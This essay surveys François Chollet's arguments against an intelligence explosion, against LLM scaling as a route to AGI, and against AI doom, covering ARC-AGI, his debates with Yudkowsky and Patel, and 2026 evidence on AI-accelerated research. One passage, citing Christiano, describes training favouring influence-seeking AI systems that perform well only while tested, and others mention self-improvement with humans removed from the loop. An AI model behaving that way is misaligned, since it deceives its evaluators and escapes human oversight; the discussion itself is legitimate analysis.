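# François Chollet's skepticism of intelligence explosion, LLM scaling and AI doom

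## Chollet's work and his definition of intelligence, to 2019

François Chollet (born 1989) is a French software engineer and artificial intelligence researcher. He created Keras, a widely used programming library for deep learning, and ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that measure how well a machine handles unfamiliar problems. He is also a prominent skeptic of several predictions about AI. Since 2012 he has argued against an intelligence explosion, a supposed runaway process in which an AI designs better AIs, each better at designing the next. He has also argued that scaling large language models (LLMs), the neural networks that learn to predict text, will not by itself produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Scaling means adding parameters, data and computing power without changing the basic method. AGI, in Chollet's usage, means a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as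 efficiently as a human can. He also rejects AI doom, the view that advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. These positions rest on his account of what intelligence is, which he formalized in 2019.

### Keras and the years at Google

Keras lets a programmer assemble a neural network in a few lines of Python and leaves the numerical work to lower-level software. Chollet began it in March 2015 as a small side project, as he recalled in freeCodeCamp's *Building online communities*. Two years later Chollet (2017) counted a hundred thousand users. By the time he left Google in November 2024 there were more than two million, according to two of the company's vice presidents, Jia and Amatriain (2024), in *Farewell and thank you for the continued partnership, Francois Chollet!*

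Chollet joined Google in 2015, after releasing Keras. He told TOPBOTS that he worked there mostly on computer vision, with some research on machine translation and automated theorem proving. In *Xception*, Chollet (2016) built an image classifier entirely from depthwise separable convolutions, which filter each channel of an image separately before mixing the channels. It slightly outperformed the earlier Inception V3 network with about the same number of parameters. In *DeepMath*, Alemi, Chollet and colleagues (2016) made an early attempt to combine deep learning with formal reasoning by training networks to choose, from a large library of mathematical statements, the premises most likely to help an automatic prover with a new conjecture. Chollet remained interested in reasoning, and the first interest he lists on his website is "algorithms capable of autonomous abstraction", which he equates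 with general intelligence.

### Why skill is a poor sign of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) complained that AI researchers had spent decades measuring skill at particular tasks, such as chess, Go or video games, and had learned little about intelligence. In people, it is fair to infer intelligence from skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and can presumably use the same ability to learn other things.

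A machine can reach the same skill by other routes. Its programmers can build in their own understanding of the game, giving it strong priors, or they can give it almost unlimited practice. Either way, the intelligence behind the skill is largely theirs. A table listing the best move for every chess position would allow perfect play, but it would be useless if one rule changed. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at champion level after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people well below champion level found strategies that beat it reliably.

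Such systems lack generalization, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet grades it by how much the situations can differ. A noughts-and-crosses program that has every possible game worked out in advance has no generalization, because it never faces uncertainty. Local generalization, or robustness, is the ability to handle new instances of a familiar task. For example, a classifier that has seen thousands of photographs of cats and dogs can sort new ones. Broad generalization, or flexibility, extends to a whole category of tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would have it, but Chollet judged that no AI system of 2019 did. Extreme generalization, of which humans are the one clear example, is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

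A situation may be new to a system but familiar to its developers, who may have prepared the system for it. Chollet therefore wants tests of what he calls developer-aware generalization, where the situation is new to both the system and its developers, so a benchmark for this needs hidden tasks.

### The formal definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of the generalization. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* simplifies this to "how quickly can you learn new skills?" This paraphrase works if "quickly" means from little experience, since the formula does not include time.

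The formal version separates the intelligent system, which learns, from the skill program it produces for a given task. The skill program plays the game or labels the picture. Chollet attributes skill to this program and intelligence to the system that made it. During training, the system meets situations, responds through its current skill program and receives feedback, a sequence Chollet calls a curriculum. After training, the last skill program faces an evaluation, whose situations may be unlike those in training.

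To quantify this, he uses algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. His main quantities are all fractions of the length of the shortest skill program that does well enough at the evaluation.

- Priors (P) are the share of that solution which the system already contains before training.
- Experience (E) is the relevant information that the system receives in training, added up step by step and divided by the length of the solution. Irrelevant data count for nothing, and so do data that tell the system what it already knows. A lesson that it failed to absorb counts again when the lesson is repeated.
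- Generalization difficulty (GD) is the share of the solution that remains to be found, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that does perfectly in training. If that program also works at the evaluation, GD is zero.
- The scope is the set of tasks under consideration. Each task has a required level of skill, θ, and a weight, w, for the value that the examiner places on it.

The formula is then:

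Intelligence = average, over all tasks in the scope, of w × θ × Σ [ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

The sum runs over every curriculum C that brings the system to the required skill, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum. Each task contributes roughly skill times generalization difficulty, divided by the sum of priors and experience.

As an invented example, suppose the shortest adequate solution to a puzzle game is 100 bits long, and w × θ equals 1. Systems A and B each start with 10 of those bits. The training examples supply another 30, which leaves 60 that each system must work out for itself. A learns the 30 bits from seeing the examples once. B retains nothing from the first two showings and needs a third, so its experience comes to 90 bits. System C's programmer wrote 90 bits of the solution into it by hand. C learns nothing from the examples and works out the last 10 bits itself.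 All three end up equally good at the game.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Contribution to intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 ÷ 1.0 = 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.11 |

A leaderboard would show A, B and C tied, but by Chollet's measure A is two and a half times as intelligent as B on this task and more than thirteen times as intelligent as C. More varied training data would have lowered a system's score on this measure, because it would have added to the system's experience and made the evaluation less different from the training.

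In Chollet's definition, intelligence is always measured relative to a scope of tasks, and he thinks the sensible scope is the tasks that humans can do. He does not regard human intelligence as universal. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, for instance, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. A different kind of mind might excel at tasks that no human would think of setting, and comparing it with us would then mean little.

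*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a sympathetic commentary in the form of a dialogue, grants that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. The doubt seems reasonable, but it only slightly weakens his definition, since Chollet wanted one that researchers could act on. The word "efficiency" causes a more practical problem. The formula counts information and leaves out computation, time, energy and risk, all of which Chollet mentions as possible additions, and readers have tended to put computation back in. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on his benchmarks, treats more than thousandfold gaps in efficiency between systems of similar accuracy as support for his framework. But those gaps come from an analysis of cost, and a system could be cheap to run because its builders had already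 supplied most of the answer, as was the case with system C.

The measure also cannot be calculated exactly. No general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary output, so the complexities in the formula are uncomputable. Chollet proposes only that researchers use a computable approximation, and he concedes that a full accounting of a system's priors is impractical. Researchers can work around these problems by holding the hard-to-measure terms constant. If every test-taker relies on the same stated priors and sees the same few examples, and the tasks are new to everyone, a plain score gives some indication of intelligence.

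### The design of ARC-AGI-1

Chollet published such a test with the paper. He called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, and later renamed it ARC-AGI; the 2019 version is now ARC-AGI-1. It consists of 1,000 handmade tasks. In each task, the test-taker sees a few pairs of input and output grids, usually about three, and the same unstated rule turns each input into its output. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and the cells come in ten colours. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and must build its output from scratch, including choosing the height and width.

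The priors that Chollet allows are those of Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what human infants are born with or acquire very early. He lists four groups:

- objectness: things hold together, persist, and affect one another by contact;
- goal-directedness: some things behave as though they had aims;
- numbers: counting, comparing and simple arithmetic with small quantities;
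- basic geometry and topology: lines, symmetry, rotation, and being inside or outside.

No task requires language or facts about the world. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) say in *ARC Prize 2024* that children typically have these priors before age four.

In 2019 Chollet released 400 tasks for training and 400 for public evaluation, and kept 200 hidden. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes how the organizers split the hidden tasks in 2024 into 100 private ones and 100 "semi-private" ones for models that run over the internet. The test-taker originally had three trials at each test grid, which later competitions cut to two, and learned after each trial only whether the answer was right. An answer was right only if every cell matched. A system's score was the percentage of evaluation tasks it solved.

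In one puzzle in the paper, each input grid has a short diagonal line of coloured cells and a red obstacle. The output extends the line until it meets the obstacle, bounces off and continues. Suppose a smaller grid of this kind has eight rows, numbered from the top, and five columns. Red fills column 5, and there are coloured cells at row 8, column 1 and row 7, column 2. A person who has studied the demonstrations uses objectness to see these two cells as the start of one line and the red column as an obstacle. They then use geometry to extend the line to row 6, column 3 and row 5, column 4. The next step would land in the red column, so the line turns back, still climbing, through row 4, column 3 and row 3, column 2 to the edge of the grid at row 2, column 1. A mistake in any of these five new cells fails the task.

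The Next Web (2020) showed readers one of the paper's puzzles, which involved lines and walls, and said they would find it very easy after three examples, while no AI system could learn to solve it from so few. The evidence that people found the tasks easy was thin at first. Two people tried the original private evaluation tasks and scored 97% and 98%, according to Chollet and colleagues. A later study at New York University gave each public evaluation task to ten online workers, and for 99% of the tasks, at least one of the ten found the solution. The study shows that people can solve the puzzles, but it is weaker evidence of how an average person would do on the whole set.

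Chollet listed further weaknesses in the test. He had not quantified how hard it was to generalize from the training tasks to the evaluation tasks, although that difficulty is a central term in his formula. No one had shown that the test was valid in the psychologist's sense, meaning that a high score predicts success at something else. He also might have misunderstood the Core Knowledge priors, or the tasks might capture them badly.

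He also worried that 1,000 tasks might overlap enough in their ideas to let a program succeed by a shortcut that required no intelligence. The first public contest, in 2020, showed that his worry was justified, since the entries relied on brute-force search and together solved 49% of the private tasks. Another weakness is that the format limits how many examples a system sees within a task but cannot stop developers from training the system beforehand on masses of similar puzzles. By 2024 one research group had released a set of 400,000. Hidden tasks protect against memorized answers, but they protect against this kind of training only to the extent that each hidden task is new.

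The all-or-nothing scoring also troubled Chollet, because it records only whether an answer was right, not how the solver reached it. *PotARCin* (2026) takes up this point for recent strong models, which have nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1. It tests whether a solver that produces the correct grid has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse on closely related cases.

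## The argument against an intelligence explosion and AI doom, 2012 to 2026

Chollet was arguing against an intelligence explosion seven years before he published his definition of intelligence. The idea comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good's 1965 argument, which Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

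### The 2012 model

In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) assumed for the sake of argument that an AI could improve itself, and asked how fast the improvements would come. He looked first at human science. By his figures, the number of scientists grew roughly tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, yet physics seemed to him to have advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. He explained this by saying that the first people into a field make the discoveries that are both important and easy. To illustrate, he simulated a field of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random amount of required effort. Researchers who could each put in the same amount of effort chose in turn from what remained. On average, the first researcher collected 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

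He then applied the same decline to an AI that studies AI. Each discovery is worth less than the one before by a factor f_i, so the Nth is worth K ÷ f_i^N, where K sets the scale. Knowledge also speeds up the work. The Nth discovery takes a time of ΔT ÷ (f_t × C), where ΔT is the time the first one took, f_t is the strength of the speed-up and C is the total value of the discoveries so far. Dividing value by time gives the rate of progress:

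rate = C × K × f_t ÷ (ΔT × f_i^N)

Because the values shrink geometrically, C approaches a fixed limit. The speed-up therefore levels off while each discovery keeps losing value, so the rate tends to zero.

The result depends on tying the speed-up to C. Someone who expects an explosion would let it compound, so that every discovery multiplies the AI's speed by f_t and the Nth takes only ΔT ÷ f_t^N. Chollet mentions this possibility but drops it from his derivation. The rate then becomes (K ÷ ΔT) × (f_t ÷ f_i)^N, which rises forever if f_t is larger than f_i. With K = 1, ΔT = 1, f_i = 1.5 and f_t = 2, the two assumptions give very different rates:

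| Discovery | Total impact so far | Rate in Chollet's version | Rate if the speed-up compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1.11 | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| 5th | 1.74 | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| 10th | 1.97 | 0.07 | 17.8 |
| 20th | 2.00 | 0.001 | 315 |

Total impact can never exceed 2 in either version, because the shrinking values add up to 2. The versions also differ less than their rates suggest. With a compounding speed-up, the AI finds everything within one unit of time. In Chollet's version, the first ten discoveries take a little over four units, and by then the AI has 98% of all there is to find. The model therefore assumes a ceiling but doesn't specify how far above human ability it lies, which is what anyone worried about superhuman AI would want to know. Chollet acknowledges that with an infinite supply of discoveries, progress would be proportional to effort. He expects new fields to replenish the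 supply only slowly, because he thinks paradigm shifts get harder to find in the same way.

He also allowed that the AI might progress exponentially at first, and that with exponentially growing resources it could keep up linear progress "or even better". The last exception is a large one, because a useful AI can earn the money for more computers, and its owners can run more copies of it. The simulation also fits the model only loosely. Impact falls by a factor of 2.6 from the first researcher to the second and by a factor of 1.3 from the second to the third, but the model needs a constant factor. Chollet had no other data and told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

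### The 2017 essay and Yudkowsky's reply

In a November 2017 essay, Chollet made the broader case that he had put off in 2012. Early readers cited the essay as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but the title on his website now has "implausibility" instead, which is a much easier claim to defend. The opening, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, cites a 2015 survey in which 29% of the AI researchers who responded called an explosion likely or highly likely, and another 21% considered it a serious possibility.

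Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the intelligence explosion idea and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He aimed only to test Chollet's arguments, not to show that an explosion would happen.

Chollet claimed that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, and concluded that every mind is specialized, an octopus's in being an octopus and a human's in being human. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem averages over worlds without any pattern, while the real world is full of patterns. His example was Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of another head at (M + 1) ÷ (M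 + N + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails give about two thirds. A program that always predicts a 73% chance of heads does slightly better if that happens to be the coin's bias, but badly on most other coins. Laplace's rule adapts to any fixed bias, but it can't detect a strict alternation of heads and tails, which a person would notice. Yudkowsky is right that some methods are more general than others in a world like ours, and that nothing in the theorem prevents a machine from being more general than a person. Chollet's own 2019 scale, from local to extreme generalization, ranks systems by breadth in much the same way.

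The essay's claim that intelligence is situational is stronger. Chollet argued that a brain needs a body, an upbringing and a culture. He said that children who grow up in the wild do not acquire language, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not last more than a few days. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. Yudkowsky agreed that every learner needs some experience but saw no reason to think it must need a lot. The program AlphaGo Zero had recently learned Go in three days by playing against itself, without records of human games, and had far surpassed human players. This shows that a machine can sometimes replace centuries of human culture with its own practice. Go is unusually suited to that, though, because a computer can play millions of games quickly and the rules determine who won, while much research depends on slow or expensive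 experiments.

Chollet also argued that if brainpower were decisive, people with extremely high IQs would take over the world. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he adds that billions of human brains have come and gone and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. Yudkowsky asked why the same reasoning would not apply to chimpanzees, since the smartest of them build no rockets, yet humans have walked on the Moon. Humans differ much less from one another than from chimpanzees. A new mental ability that needed ten genetic parts, each present in half the population, would appear in only about one person in a thousand, so natural selection could hardly favour it. Even John von Neumann was therefore a slight variation on the ordinary human design, and his example is little evidence of what a much larger or faster mind could do. Chollet's observation about single brains also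 has little bearing on a company that runs thousands of copies of an AI at once.

Chollet's best argument is that civilization is a system that already improves itself, since people use books, computers and science to make better tools. He expected AI to join this process without changing its character, and he argued that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky compared this argument to dismissing the danger of a supernova because thermonuclear weapons already exist. He gave a similar answer to the point that growth must stop somewhere, calling the inference "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova is not infinitely hot, but nobody could survive one. That objection also works against the ceiling in the 2012 model.

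Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks exist. He imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but still had to wait for their experiments, and guessed that progress might speed up fiftyfold. By that estimate, bottlenecks would remove most of the gain from faster thinking, but the remaining speedup would still transform the field. He and Chollet disagreed about how much bottlenecks would slow progress, which neither had measured.

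Chollet went too far in claiming that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor. Yudkowsky pointed to world GDP, which has grown exponentially even though any of its inputs might have held it back. The example refutes the general claim but gives little support to an explosion, because exponential growth can be slow, as in an economy that grows by a few per cent a year. Yudkowsky "broadly" agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear and allowed that physics might be running out of discoveries, but he mostly blamed bureaucracy and the limits of human brains, which cannot copy their knowledge into one another. The explanation matters because AI could remove delays that people cause, but if the easy discoveries are gone, faster researchers will use up the remaining ones sooner.

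Chollet kept to his position in a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. In an extract from the interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he first objects that the argument for an intelligence explosion relies on an implicit definition of intelligence.

### Evidence from AI research done by AI

By 2026 AI companies were measuring how much their own systems contribute to research. In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November the company published a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes'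 *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Chollet's bottleneck argument would predict this unevenness, since people are still needed for the tasks that agents fail at. OpenAI itself expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent activity, because research has "many potential bottlenecks". But success rates on the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months, so a bottleneck may disappear within months.

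METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated the overall effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Salvaggio reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that it attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. These estimates are highly uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other researchers cannot check the reasoning.

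Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80% is too high. AI that makes researchers more productive gives a company a reason to buy more computing power for experiments, and counting this brings AI's share below half. He illustrates the point with an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

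If compute stays fixed, doubling the labour raises progress by only 46%. A thousandfold increase in labour would raise it about 45-fold, close to Yudkowsky's 2017 guess. Nobody knows whether the equation holds over that range, but it shows that a severe bottleneck can still allow an enormous jump.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before any further training. Loss has fallen over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the trend alone is not enough to determine how much of the improvement came from AI doing research. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, nevertheless takes self-improvement seriously, writing that AI companies must not let AI improve itself without human oversight.

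Several skeptics now make versions of Chollet's argument that account for the new evidence. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that models are helping to improve models but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task and leave them the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. In a May 2024 post collected by Willison, Chollet similarly complained that using language models to produce a hundred times more low-quality papers would slow science down.

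Patel has long argued, much as Chollet does, that current models lack basic learning abilities, but still expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). A person can therefore accept Chollet's criticism of today's models and reject his view of self-improvement.

The evidence counts against the 2017 essay's prediction that better artificial brains would make no qualitative difference to a roughly linear process. Progress at Anthropic appears to have doubled in speed, with AI responsible for much of the increase. This does not yet show an intelligence explosion, because the 2012 model also allows for rapid growth at the start. A better test would be whether progress keeps accelerating at a company whose research compute has stopped growing.

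Chollet is now trying to build a self-improving system. According to The Decoder, his lab, Ndea, plans a system that discovers new abstractions as it solves problems and adds them to a library for reuse. Summify's *François Chollet*, an automated summary of his Y Combinator interview about ARC-AGI-3, describes the aim as removing humans from the loop of continuous improvement. That wording may be the software's, so it is weak evidence of what he said. The aim would be consistent with his claim that self-improving systems are common and eventually slow down, but it would remove human engineers from the process, one of the bottlenecks that make a slow pace plausible.

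### Chollet's view of the risks

The danger that Chollet has described in most detail comes from companies that use AI on the public. In *What worries me about AI*, published in March 2018, he warned that social networks can both observe what people think and choose what they see. An algorithm can therefore show someone a post, measure the reaction, adjust and try again until the person's opinions move in the desired direction. For instance, if a user posts an unwelcome view, the network can show the post only to people who will attack it, which may eventually lead the user to give up the view. He thought that AI would keep getting better at such manipulation while the human mind kept the same weaknesses.

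He considered search engines much less dangerous, because users can easily switch to a competitor if the results are poor. *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?*, in Nautilus, quotes the contrary view that search engines also try to predict what people will find engaging. Chollet proposed letting users set the goals of their own feeds and having every feed show what it is optimizing for and how much time the user has spent on it.

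This seems to conflict with the essay of four months earlier, in which Chollet argued that intelligence gives its owner no exceptional power. Here a fairly narrow algorithm can steer large groups of people because a company has given it a goal and access to them. Chollet could reply that the company holds the power, but an AI with similar access and a badly chosen goal could do similar damage even if its owners meant well.

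Chollet's 2019 definition separates intelligence from goals. The formula has no term for a system's goals, and the examiner chooses the tasks, so a highly intelligent system need not seek power. People who fear AI doom usually accept this separation but worry that a very capable system could acquire bad goals, and the definition alone is not enough to determine whether it would.

In a post of 13 November 2023, preserved by Willison, Chollet wrote that regulation might be needed for reckless deployment of potentially harmful applications and for monopolistic behaviour by some providers of language models. He thought the technology itself needed no more regulation than databases do, and called limits on the size or computing power of models "pointless". His concern about monopoly fits his long-standing interest in making AI widely available, which he pursued through the open-source Keras. His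 dismissal of compute limits is harder to reconcile with his bottleneck argument, because if a lack of compute holds back AI research, limiting compute should slow progress. Tadepalli draws that conclusion about the compute used for research.

That post is also the latest in Willison's collection to address whether AI is dangerous enough to restrict, and it does not mention extinction. It predates the agents that now do part of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of the scientists closest to that work have become alarmed. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that in September 2026 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists at both companies in warning that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and in urging governments to act.

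Other arguments for AI doom do not depend on an intelligence explosion, including one that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He argued that training improves whatever people can measure, which may differ from what they want. It may also favour systems that seek influence, since these have a reason to perform well while people are testing them. Both could happen in systems that Chollet would call skilled rather than intelligent. If Chollet is right that progress will be slow, people would have more time to notice and correct these problems, but his argument gives no reason to think that training will produce the right goals.

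## The case against scaling language models, 2017 to mid-2024

Chollet's case against scaling is older than today's LLMs. He first made it against deep learning in general, in *The limitations of deep learning* and *The future of deep learning*, two essays published on the Keras blog in May 2017.

### Neural networks as smooth maps

Chollet describes a neural network as a chain of simple geometric transformations. Each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, becomes a point in a space with many dimensions. Each layer moves the points, until photographs of cats lie in one region, for example, and photographs of dogs in another. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly adjusting it in whichever direction reduces its errors. This works only if the transformations are differentiable, so the map from inputs to outputs must be smooth and continuous.

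Chollet concluded that a network is reliable only near its training examples. A network might need millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the Moon, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts. He also concluded that most computer programs have no smooth equivalent that a network could learn. The current edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, uses addition as an example. The sums 4,998 + 1 and 4,999 + 1 look almost the same, but in the second, carrying changes every digit. A network that has seen many sums estimates the answer from similar ones and keeps making occasional mistakes. Chollet therefore expected more layers and more data to help only superficially.

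Smoothness alone does not prove this, because a smooth function can closely approximate a sudden jump. The argument also needs the empirical claim that no network of practical size can learn most programs from the data available. In 2017 Chollet predicted that a deep learning model could not learn to turn a new product description into a codebase, even from millions of descriptions paired with their source code. He was wrong about programming. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, acknowledges the commercial success of coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Unlike the networks of 2017, these tools can reason at length and run code, but he had said that programming was out of reach for deep learning "no matter how much data" it had.

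His remedy was program synthesis, searching for a program that reproduces given examples instead of fitting a network's weights to them. A search can find a general rule from two or three examples, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Chollet wanted to combine the methods, using networks for intuition about where to search and explicit programs for reasoning. His early example was AlphaGo, in which neural networks guided a search algorithm that people had written. A future system would also build a library of reusable program components, as Ndea now plans to do. He thought such a system might count as AGI, though he dismissed the idea of a resulting "robot apocalypse" as fantasy.

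### Language models as stores of programs

In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), Chollet applied this picture to LLMs. He started with word2vec, a 2013 Google model that represented words as points in space. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point near "queen", so a direction in the space worked as a simple function that turned male nouns into female ones. He argued that an LLM contains millions of far more complex functions, which he called vector programs.

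On this account, a prompt is a database query. If a user asks for a poem to be rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite in the style of" locate a program, and the poem and Shakespeare's name are its inputs. Since the space is continuous, the model can also interpolate between stored programs, which lets it give answers that appear nowhere in its training data. Rewording a prompt can make the answer better or worse because the new wording points to a slightly different program.

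The theory predicts that a model will do well on a familiar puzzle and badly on an altered version, even if the alteration makes it easier. Chollet's textbook gives the example of the trick question of which is heavier, a kilo of steel or a kilo of feathers. The internet is full of this question, and a model that has stored the answer will correctly reply that they weigh the same. If the question is about ten kilos of steel and one of feathers, the wording is almost unchanged, so the model should retrieve the same answer. ChatGPT did this for a few months after its release.

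Later models got the question right. Chollet credited the more than 25,000 people who, he says, work for AI companies correcting such failures one at a time. He may be right, but this explanation makes his theory hard to refute. A failure on an altered puzzle confirms the theory, while a success can always be attributed to a patch or to training data that outsiders cannot inspect. ARC-AGI-1 was valuable here because its tasks were hidden, so success on them could count as evidence against the theory.

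Chollet developed the argument in *It's Not About Scale, It's About Abstraction*, a keynote at the AGI-24 conference in Seattle in August 2024. According to Metacast's machine transcript, he compared skill to a road network and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect places that nobody planned for. He also distinguished two kinds of abstraction, which getAbstract summarizes as value-centric and program-centric. The value-centric kind works with continuous distances, as when a face detector judges how close an image is to typical faces. The program-centric kind works with discrete structures, where being close is not enough. The rule in the bouncing-line puzzle, for example, works for a line of any colour, but one wrong step ruins the result. Chollet thought deep learning suited the first kind, while the second needed a search through possible programs.

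### The contests and the ARC Prize

The first ARC contest, on the data science platform Kaggle in 2020, offered $20,000 and attracted 913 teams. The winner searched by brute force through combinations of handwritten operations and solved about 20% of the private tasks. Chollet and colleagues report that no deep learning entry scored above 1% and that OpenAI's GPT-3, prompted directly, scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks. Lab42, a Swiss AI laboratory, ran "ARCathons" in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. By early 2024 the best score was only about 34%, even though developers had scaled up LLMs more than 10,000-fold since 2020, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

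That comparison makes Chollet's case look slightly stronger than it is, because contest entries had to run on modest hardware, which excluded the largest models. Direct tests of large models are better evidence. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's strongest models in mid-2024, scored 9% on the public evaluation tasks and 5% on the semi-private ones when asked for the answer directly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% and 14%. In his keynote, Chollet granted that such scores implied "non-zero intelligence" unless they came from memorized patterns. If they came from a kernel of reasoning, he added, it might be possible to scale that up.

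Chollet's best evidence came from a model with 240 million parameters, perhaps a thousandth of the size of the leading LLMs. Jack Cole, a contestant, scored around 35% with it by using test-time adaptation, which lets a system search, reason or retrain on a new problem while solving it. Cole's model retrained briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering. Cole had also trained it beforehand on millions of artificial puzzles, but by Chollet's account it scored only 1–2% without the retraining, which suggests that the adaptation made most of the difference.

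On 11 June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize. It offered more than $1 million in prizes, the largest for the first team to reach 85% on the private tasks, and required winners to publish their code. The prize's website said that "AGI progress has stalled". The Decoder reported that Chollet wanted to steer research back towards general intelligence and away from LLMs. In a survey of 475 experts published in March 2025, quoted in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

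### The debate with Dwarkesh Patel

On the day of the launch, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a long interview with the two founders. Patel made the case for LLMs, partly on behalf of friends who expected AGI within a couple of years.

Chollet and Patel disagreed most about whether enough memorization turns into intelligence. Patel argued that a model has limited capacity, so it has to compress what it learns. One program that can do many things takes less space than many separate programs, so he thought a bigger model might find increasingly general programs, up to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar kinds of problem. His best example was Google's Gemini 1.5. Given a dictionary and a grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 speakers, it could translate into that language, which was not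 in its training data. Chollet guessed that the model had found a suitable template in its vast training data. His theory can easily explain away successes with guesses like this.

Chollet's argument from the ARC puzzles was stronger. He said that if LLMs could learn new skills so efficiently, they should find these puzzles easy, since a short Python program can solve each one and children can solve many of them. He accepted that LLMs generalize to some degree and that people also rely heavily on memory. But he thought that LLMs, as smooth curves fitted to training data, could generalize only to similar cases, while the world keeps changing in ways that no training set covers. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. He said LLMs could decode it when the shift was a common one such as three or five, but not when it was nine, which would be no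 harder for someone who understood the method.

By this stage the two sides were closer than they sounded, since Patel's friends agreed that scaling was not enough and that models also needed a way to reason deliberately. They expected to add this fairly easily, for instance by rewarding a model for chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. Chollet thought adding it was the hard part. He was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would score 80% on ARC within a year, but agreed that if one did, AI would quite possibly be on track for AGI, provided that nobody had trained the model to anticipate the test.

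They also argued about jobs. "AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy", a 2022 essay in Chollet's newsletter, *Sparks in the Wind*, used "automation" for handling situations covered by a system's designers or training data, and "autonomy" for handling situations they had not covered. Patel asked when a manager would notice that a newly hired programmer was really an LLM. "Probably on the first day," Chollet answered, because programmers constantly face new problems. He predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years. Patel replied that most people spend years drilling standard techniques and seldom invent anything, so a model that had learned those techniques might do trillions of dollars' worth of work without meeting Chollet's definition of intelligence. Chollet conceded that memorization could automate almost anything that did not change.

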